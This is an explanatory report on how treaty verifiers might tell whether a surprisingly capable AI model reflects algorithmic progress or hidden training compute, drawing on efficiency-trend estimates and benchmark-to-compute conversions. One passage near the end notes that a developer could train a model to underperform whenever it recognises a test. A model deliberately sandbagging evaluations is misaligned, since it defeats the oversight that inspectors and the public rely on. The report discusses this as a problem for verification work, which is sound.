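# How to tell algorithmic innovation from hidden compute when an AI model's capability jumps

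## The question a verifier faces

Several proposed AI agreements would cap the computation used to train a single model. Such a cap relies on each state to report what its developers used. A verifier (a state or international body that checks whether parties comply) compares the report with other available evidence, including the finished model. Sometimes a model is much stronger than an informed observer would expect from its declared computation. The developer may have found a more efficient method, or it may have trained with undeclared chips.

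Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A state declares a run of 3 × 10²⁴, but the verifier tests the model and finds that it performs about as well as models trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵, six times the declared amount. The test scores fit two explanations equally well. Either the declaration is true and the developer made a sixfold efficiency gain without breaking any rule, or the developer used the same methods as everyone else, the run used nearly twice the cap, and the state hid five-sixths of it.

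### Training compute, and why agreements cap it

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The developer feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

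The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tell developers how to count training compute for the EU's AI Act, give two formulas. The hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The other, C ≈ 6 × P × D, needs only the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the correction is calculated backwards through the model.

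Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At half utilisation, a thousand of them would take about ten weeks to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the declared run in the example. A developer hiding compute in this example would have to conceal another five thousand H100s for the same ten weeks. By the second formula, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens also takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

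The two formulas rarely agree exactly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. The Commission accepts declarations within 30% of the reported figure. So a model that looks 1.5 times too good for its compute may only reflect how the compute was counted, but a factor of six is well outside that margin of error.

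Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly), and practice in step-by-step reasoning. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training used 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends. The balance has since shifted toward post-training, which Erben and colleagues estimate used about 20% of the compute for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

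*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, caps compute as a proxy for what trained systems can do. Its authors would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training a model. Compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and the chips that supply it are expensive, specialised and needed in the thousands for frontier models.

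Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an older model that uses more than 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspectors, estimate the FLOP, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 10²², about a week of computing on 16 H100s, there is no oversight. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. A run of 3 × 10²⁴, Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-V3, would openly break this ban, so the example above assumes a looser cap, though the verifier faces the same difficulty under either one.

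A FLOP cap also becomes outdated, because the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year. As it falls, more actors become able to violate the cap, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the threshold at which a control stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Legislators do not always update their caps in time. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the figure, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

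### What a declaration counts

The figure for the compute used to train a model depends heavily on the counting rule. The Commission's general principle is to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples with another model and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But under the same guidelines, it may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to do exploratory research that only taught the staff something, to train reward models (which do the grading in reinforcement learning), and to train any parent model whose outputs the new model learned from.

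Other rules count compute differently. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data and let a developer skip detailed tracking of operations that add up to less than 20% of the total. The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. On a plain reading, this excludes generating training text, which changes no parameters.

Developers who publish figures without being bound by a treaty differ just as much in what they count. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a total for its own small model that leaves out reinforcement learning, and warns that the figures it plots for rival models cover different stages for different models. *Thomson* (2026), which follows the EU's hardware method, includes even the 32 chips used only to score outputs during reinforcement learning. A verifier who compares declared totals without checking what each one includes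 will find gaps that nobody created on purpose.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better methods or better data. Effective compute folds it into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method

An efficiency gain of 6 means that the developer gets from one unit of compute what the reference method gets from six. To a first approximation, capability depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so a verifier can't tell from capability alone whether a developer used better algorithms or more compute. In the rows below, one unit is the declared 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each row describes a model of the same strength.

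| Physical compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute | Undeclared | Over a 10²⁵ cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 1 | 6 | 5 units | Yes |
| 3 units | 2 | 6 | 2 units | No |
| 2 units | 3 | 6 | 1 unit | No |
| 1 unit | 6 | 6 | None | No |

The verifier can infer the product, 6, from the model's strength, but not either factor. The declaration would supply the missing number, but its accuracy is in doubt. The middle rows are also awkward because the developer has a real innovation and has also lied about a run that would have been legal if the state had declared it in full.

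Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores and investigating models that score unusually well for the compute their developers reported. This works only to the extent that the verifier knows what efficiency to expect. An unexplained capability gain is therefore the amount by which a model exceeds the capability expected from its declared compute and release date. The release date accounts for ordinary progress across the field. In the example, if developers in general have become three times as efficient as the reference method, only a factor of two still needs explaining. Scher (2026) includes tests for such gains among the 28 verification mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but notes that the comparison works only for models the verifier can test.

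The identity is also crude, because the efficiency gain differs between purposes. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes is the same base model with extra reasoning training. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has not published the figures, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Two honest developers with the same total FLOP can therefore produce models with very different capabilities if they divide it differently between training stages.

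### Seven explanations for the same gap

A verifier must weigh seven possible explanations for the sixfold gap, alone or in combination: better algorithms, better data, distillation, tuning to the tests, more compute when the model is used, a declaration that lawfully left out some stages, and concealed training. Under a limit that caps only FLOP, concealed training is the only violation.

Better algorithms are the innocent explanation that most resembles cheating, since they act on every kind of task at once, as extra compute does. Large single jumps have happened. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold on its own. So a sixfold gain from one invention would be surprising but has a precedent. (Under an agreement that also restricts research, as their draft does, the invention could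 itself be the breach.)

Better data means cleaner or better-chosen text, or text and exercises that other models wrote. It makes each training operation improve the model more, without changing the run's FLOP count. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, presumably on the narrow tasks the data targeted.

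Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, for about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. A verifier who counted only the student's compute would see a roughly thirtyfold efficiency gain, even though most of the compute had gone into the teacher. The Commission's rule leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. The draft treaty would treat the teacher as a separate training run, so the student would not violate it, but the teacher would if it was over the cap or undeclared. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may have had no teacher compute to declare.

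Tuning a model to the tests raises its score but leaves its underlying ability roughly unchanged. Erben and colleagues, who worry mainly about developers lowering scores to escape regulation, list selective training on benchmark-like tasks as one way to do so. Developers can also use it to raise scores. An agreement might well punish this as misleading the inspectors, but it uses no hidden chips.

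A modest model can look like a much bigger one if it uses more compute when it runs, either by writing longer chains of reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also count scaffolds, the software and tools that developers build around a model, among the gains that need no larger training run. Training totals don't include the compute or scaffolds a model uses when it runs, and a cap on training doesn't limit them.

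A developer can lawfully leave a large share of its compute out of a report. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that trained small language models entirely on synthetic text. Its cluster used 16,044 GPU-hours, including 10,804 for generating text and 4,936 for training. That total excludes thousands of calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for the helper models. Because the team released the text, the Commission's rule would let the team omit the compute used to generate it. The team could then truthfully report only the training compute, which is less than a third of what the project used on its own chips.

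The remaining possibility is concealed training, which is compute that contributed to the model and that the state left out of its declaration, although the rules required it to be included. This always makes the declaration false, whether or not it takes the run over the cap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two sources of concealed training in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A developer can misreport how it used chips in a data centre the verifier knows about, or it can use chips the verifier doesn't know exist. Inspecting the known data centre's records can expose the misreporting, but it doesn't help find the unknown chips.

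## How fast training efficiency has been improving

The pace of ordinary progress determines how much of the sixfold gap still needs explaining. If the models used to calculate the expected figure came out a year before the suspicious model, a threefold efficiency gain per year would leave a factor of two unexplained. A tenfold gain would explain the whole gap, and the model would even be slightly weak for its declared compute. Careful researchers have published both rates since 2024, and one analysis found a rate of about sixtyfold.

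All of these estimates are observational. Researchers inferred them from data on existing models and did not retrain old models at full scale. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rarely stay useful long enough to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025.

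### Fitted curves and lines through the cheapest models

The figure people quote most comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and scored each by how well it predicted the next token in passages from Wikipedia and from an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. The prediction error, or loss, falls in a fairly regular way as models get bigger and read more:

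loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues added only that N and D count for more each year. A model from 2020 is treated as though it had more parameters and more data than an identical model from 2019, and the fit determines how much more. Because training compute rises with N × D, multiplying the yearly gain on N by the yearly gain on D gives the yearly gain in effective compute.

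Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold saving, but they doubt that figure because they found no saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. Their rate covers only pre-training.

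*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure, the "time horizon" tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To estimate how much extra compute would lengthen the horizon with methods held fixed, the paper compares models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share methods but differ in size. Within these families, the horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45. At that rate, doubling the horizon every seven months requires something like 14 times more effective compute each year. Growth in physical compute supplies roughly a factor of four, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better methods. The 95% interval is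 about 2× to 37×, and the 0.45 exponent is based on only those two families.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level has fallen. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from March 2023 to September 2025. At each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line through them on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the factor by which the required compute fell each year. The twelve slopes ranged from 2.1× to almost 30,000×, with a median of 16× and an average of 57× when weighted towards levels with more data. Scher doesn't take any of these figures at face value, and his overall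 estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, its successor Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, roughly one-eleventh as much. The newer model also wrote about seven times as many tokens to answer the same tests, so some of the work had moved from training to use.

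Other estimates fall in between. The main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, gave 6× a year. Anson Ho, a lead researcher on the 2024 study, reviewed the whole literature for Epoch AI in February 2026 and estimated 10×, adding that his number might change from day to day. The last column below converts each central rate into the time that developers in general would need to make a sixfold saving.

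| Estimate | Covers | Saving per year | Range | Time for a sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 20 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | 17 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |
| Epoch AI (review) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 9 months |
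| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 7 months |

The range for Ho and colleagues is a later estimate based on updated data, which is why it is much wider than their original interval. The ranges overlap almost completely. If efficiency improves 2× a year, a sixfold saving takes about two and a half years, and at 200× a year it takes about four months.

### What goes wrong in the estimates

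Each of Scher's lines passes through two to eight models. Early versions of his analysis gave an improvement of about 200× a year, until he found that a couple of the compute figures in Epoch AI's database were wrong. Such errors don't average out, because the method keeps only the model with the least training compute at each capability level, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated.

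The 30,000× slope has a different cause. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. That tenfold improvement was not developed in a week. In a similar case from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a saving of more than 200 million-fold a year. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result, Scher removed both. The weighted average dropped from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

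These pairs spoil the trend lines, but a verifier should find them more useful than the trend. They show how far apart two developers can be in the same month without, as far as anyone knows, hiding anything: a factor of five in one case and about ten in the other. The sixfold gap in the example lies between them. (The caveat is that the compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and compute is the very thing in dispute.)

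The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this assumption can bias the estimate of progress. Developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If those with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates progress over time. But a company whose methods already put it in the lead has less reason to pay for a huge run. If that is the usual pattern, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress.

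Whitfill's one piece of evidence for the overstatement is that Ho and colleagues' fit put the exponent β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, put it at about 0.37. The estimated exponential growth rate has β in the denominator, so a β nine times too small makes that rate nine times too high. If the correction held in full, an estimate of tripling every year would fall to growth of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better developers used more data or less.

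The term that causes the bias matters more here than the size of the bias. That term is the amount by which one developer beats its contemporaries, which is what a verifier sees in a surprisingly strong model. A baseline that assumes there is no such gap gives the average rate of progress but doesn't show how much honest developers vary around that average.

Later models have had more chances to train on material resembling the benchmarks, which makes efficiency seem to have grown faster than it has. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only a little, because some of the gains carry over to other work. Scher's index has a related problem. It includes tasks where the model acts as an agent and uses tools, which hardly anybody trained for in 2023, so older models look weak. His data also lack weak early models. GPT-4 is the first model in them to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although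 weaker models trained with less compute must have passed at least the lowest level earlier. As a result, the trend lines for the compute needed to reach those levels start too high and fall too fast.

Most compute figures also leave out post-training. Scher estimates that it added less than 10% for most models in his data, though Grok 4 is a clear exception. The omission is getting worse because developers now put more of their compute into post-training. Anyone using a baseline built on the old figures will mistake some of that compute for algorithmic innovation.

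### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Catch-up" progress, the term in Scher's title, is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency at the best capability anyone has reached. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe because it requires only dates, scores and compute figures. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to build today's best model, and nobody has spent the money to find out. Researchers usually estimate this by training a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolating.

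Catch-up should be faster because a follower can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing, and because it knows that the goal is reachable and often roughly how the leader got there. On the other hand, Scher suggests that better methods might matter more at the frontier than anywhere else if extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains there, though he isn't sure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

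How unusual the sixfold saving in the example looks depends heavily on which rate applies. If the suspicious model only matches what a rival achieved a year earlier, the saving is about seven months of ordinary catching up on Scher's central figure. If it beats every existing model, a rate like Ho and colleagues' 3× is probably the better comparison, and the saving is more than a year and a half of progress made in one step.

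Distillation separates the two cases further. Epoch AI points out that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others match that model for less, but it doesn't let anyone get past it with another 10²⁵. A model that sets a new record therefore can't owe its lead to a rival's outputs. It could owe it to a stronger model that the same developer never released, whose run would need declaring too. (Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.)

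Studies treat distilled models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main estimate. Scher includes them, arguing that trailing developers will keep learning from leading ones and that it's often unclear from public information which models are distilled. His choice makes sense for a developer with access to a stronger model, but his rate is too high for a developer without it. Scher mentions one such loss of access, a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

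*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a gain of 3× a year, which is easy to confuse with these figures, but it is for the efficiency of running models, not training them. The estimate comes from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. It is of little use for estimating how much compute a training run should need.

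### How much of the gain is better data

If training efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, in 2019. Both are transformers, and Ho finds it hard to see how the differences in design could account for a factor anywhere near that.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post that its writer presents as a non-expert's quick attempt, adds up the known improvements to the core method since 2018. Mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency by perhaps 2× to 3×. Five other well-known changes together add less than 1.5×, and the estimate includes another 2× for tricks not on the list. The total is under 10× over the whole period, or about 30% a year. It excludes the transformer itself and the 2022 correction known as Chinchilla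 scaling, which changed the balance between model size and training data.

Better data probably explains much of the gap. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages, and now they spend heavily on filtered, expert-written and synthetic text. Ho notes that Surge AI, a supplier of human-written data, had revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025. But he isn't fully convinced by this explanation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. Part of the rest may come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study can't help settle the question because its fit doesn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

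The blog post tests its account on nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post's rough estimate is that this 600-fold saving comes from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better algorithms, 2.5× fuller use of the chips and 8× better data. Only the algorithms and the data would lower a FLOP count, and together they give 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

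A verifier who counts chip-hours rather than operations can make the same mistake. If engineers raise a cluster's utilisation from 40% to 60%, it does 1.5 times as much training in the same number of chip-hours. This looks like an efficiency gain to the verifier, although the cluster has used more compute, measured in FLOP. According to the post, some developers' claims of rapid algorithmic progress may count such gains twice, once as better algorithms and once as growth in compute.

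### How large a single jump can be

Training efficiency improves in uneven steps, which yearly rates average out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that multiply the value of its compute, often by about 1.2×, sometimes by about 2×, and once in a while by about 10×. If so, a developer could reach a sixfold gain through one rare discovery, or through two 2× improvements and two 1.2× improvements, which multiply to almost six.

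The transformer improved training efficiency by about 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinchilla scaling was worth 8 to 16 months of progress. That gain came from fixing a mistake that every developer had been making, and any of them could have found the fix first and kept it secret.

The latest big jump came with reasoning models such as o1. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained roughly as much on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times the training compute. That makes the step about as large as the transformer. Other post-training techniques have had effects of the same order. A 2023 study usually found that a single technique gave a gain equivalent to 5 to 30 times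 the training compute.

A verifier testing OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 would have found an unexplained gain of about 10× on those tests, larger than the gap in the example, even though the gain came from algorithmic innovation rather than hidden compute. A developer that makes such a discovery first stays ahead of the trend by the full size of the jump until others catch up.

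The trend also changed after the jump. Epoch AI tested several descriptions of progress since 2023, and the best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warns that the split isn't clean, because developers were also putting more compute into reinforcement learning and into each answer at around the same time. A baseline drawn before late 2024 would have wrongly suggested hidden compute in many models a year later.

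### AI systems that speed up AI research

Something similar may be happening again, and this time the cause could be AI itself. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

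The METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. A verifier has to answer a similar question, but METR could answer it because it had seen Anthropic's compute figures, and a verifier who suspects a false declaration can't rely on the developer's figures in that way. Although Anthropic cooperated, it redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A developer accused of hiding compute would have the same reason for secrecy, because the best way to prove an innovation is usually to reveal it.

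If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling the pace of capability gains would then take two years of that growth in one, or 144×. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to improve 36× a year, and a sixfold saving takes six months instead of twenty. With METR's lower figure of 1.4× the pace, efficiency would improve about 8× a year, and with 2.9× it would improve more than 300×. This rough calculation assumes that capability rises by equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, which is only approximately true, but the baseline is clearly very sensitive to the change in pace, which METR can't pin down.

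In a November 2026 response to the METR report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) questioned whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its old speed by now. Instead, each company has sped up once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic's speedup could be a delayed effect of reasoning models. This is a good argument about 2025, and it fits METR's own view that other factors mattered more then. It is weaker against the current acceleration, the only part METR attributes mostly to AI, because research agents improved a lot over the following year.

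*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the METR findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when overall progress has sped up, plausibly because of AI, to twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. There are signs of acceleration at OpenAI too. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

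*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, translates METR's figures into a 1.7× acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If a specialist group's model can be that wrong over three months, a verifier shouldn't expect a rate of progress written into a treaty to stay accurate for years.

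The speed-up is also likely to be uneven. A company whose best research agents are still unreleased can make gains that nobody else can, so real differences in training efficiency between developers could widen even if the average barely moved. A developer could then quite believably attribute a sixfold gain to an improvement found by its own AI.

An agreement to cap compute would itself change the trend. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so in the long run efficiency grows at a rate nearly proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If a treaty halved that growth, progress in efficiency would roughly halve too. They assume that research labour, human or AI, is never the bottleneck, but the METR findings cast doubt on this. A sixfold jump in the fifth year of a cap would be alarming if progress depends on experimental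 compute and the cap has restricted that as well, because efficiency should then be rising slowly. If AI researchers can make up for the missing compute, a jump of that size might be normal for one year.

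## What a surprisingly strong model can show by itself

The baseline for ordinary progress is unreliable, but a verifier may have little else to use. A state that refuses inspections may still sell its models abroad, and anyone who buys access can test them.

Scher's 2026 catalogue of verification mechanisms includes "Evaluating AI models to detect unexplained capability gains". Third parties would test models during an agreement that restricts both compute and research. Capabilities should then stop improving, so a stronger model is a sign that somebody is still making progress on compute or research. Scher thinks the tests would help most where inspectors can see little of AI development, for instance because governments lacked the political will to let them in.

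The inference is weaker if an agreement caps only compute, because legal research should then keep making models better.

Scher acknowledges that the tests do nothing against a wholly secret project, although they could work if developers had to hand over models before release. Researchers also have no strong basis for predicting how compute, data and algorithms will affect what a model can do, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher therefore concludes that test results can't be definitive evidence and can "only indicate a need for further investigation". The catalogue ranks its entries by a rough judgement of cost and benefit, and it places these tests eleventh out of twelve for monitoring declared organisations, well behind AI-assisted code review and resident auditors.

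Test awareness matters more here than in ordinary safety testing, because a developer with hidden compute wants its model to look weaker than it is and could train it to do badly whenever it recognises a test. An unremarkable score is therefore poor evidence that the developer is being honest about its compute.

### Converting a capability gain into compute

Before it can call a model "six times too good", the verifier has to convert test scores into FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a way to do this. It starts by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and the formula

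score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

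A second formula relates capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

F is the training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b, which the paper calls algorithmic quality, covers everything else that makes training efficient, including better data. With the paper's average value of k, each doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

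Compute and methods improve together over time, so a line fitted through all models would mix their effects. The paper instead estimates k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the unrounded values average 0.168. Subtracting k ln F from a model's capability then leaves its b. Among undistilled models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year. A rise of Δb cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(Δb / k), and exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, which gives the paper's figure of 6× a year.

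The same arithmetic works for a single suspicious model. Suppose it beats the capability expected from its declared compute by ΔC. Either its b is higher than usual by ΔC, or its F is larger than declared by a factor of exp(ΔC / k), or some of each. The formula can't separate these cases, but the verifier can use it to calculate how much hidden compute would explain the whole difference. The sixfold gap in the running example corresponds to 0.30 units, slightly less than the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The table shows the compute ratio that 0.30 units corresponds to at different values of k.

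| Source of k | k | Compute factor | Implied run, if the state declared 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 3.9× | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4.5× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5.3× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 12× | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

A lower k implies more hidden compute, because if extra compute adds little capability, a given jump takes a lot of it. The LLaMA 3.1 value puzzled the researchers because they would have suspected distillation but knew of no sign that Meta had distilled the smaller models. They distrust the value but had no good reason to drop it. The pooled value in the first row is probably too high because it counts some gains from better methods as gains from compute, so a verifier who used it would underestimate how much compute a developer might be hiding.

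If hidden compute is the whole explanation, a surplus of 0.30 units implies a run over the 10²⁵ cap in every row, while a surplus of 0.20 units implies one only in the LLaMA 3.1 row. So for a moderately surprising model, whether the verifier suspects a breach can depend on which family of Meta models it used for calibration.

The formula also assumes that an innovation is worth the same at every scale. Some innovations may instead raise k, so their advantage would grow with compute. Suppose a new method matches the old ones at 10²¹ FLOP but raises k from 0.168 to 0.198, a smaller difference than the one between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. At 10²⁵ FLOP the new method would be 0.28 units ahead, and a verifier using the old k would mistake this for about five times the compute. The paper's data included too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute to test how algorithmic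 progress depends on scale.

OpenAI's o1 allows a rough check on the conversion. With high reasoning effort, it scores 2.28 on the paper's scale, 0.51 above GPT-4o. At the average k, this gap corresponds to 21 times the training compute, and the three LLaMA values give 13 to 70 times. But according to Epoch AI, o1 is GPT-4o with additional reasoning training. That training probably added less than a tenth to the compute, so the conversion is too high by a factor of about twenty. It comes from families of ordinary language models of different sizes, and reasoning training takes far less compute for the same gain in capability.

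### How precisely tests measure capability

Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version of the paper's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on those two models' scores on both scales, one index point equals about 0.042 of the paper's units, or a factor of roughly 1.3 in compute, so the sixfold gap is about seven points.

Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval for nearly every model. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, has an index of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points in either direction corresponds to a little over a factor of two in compute, before counting uncertainty about k. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an index of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, and the distance from the estimate to the top corresponds to a factor of more than 30. A sixfold gap in compute would usually stand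 out from this noise, but a twofold gap would not.

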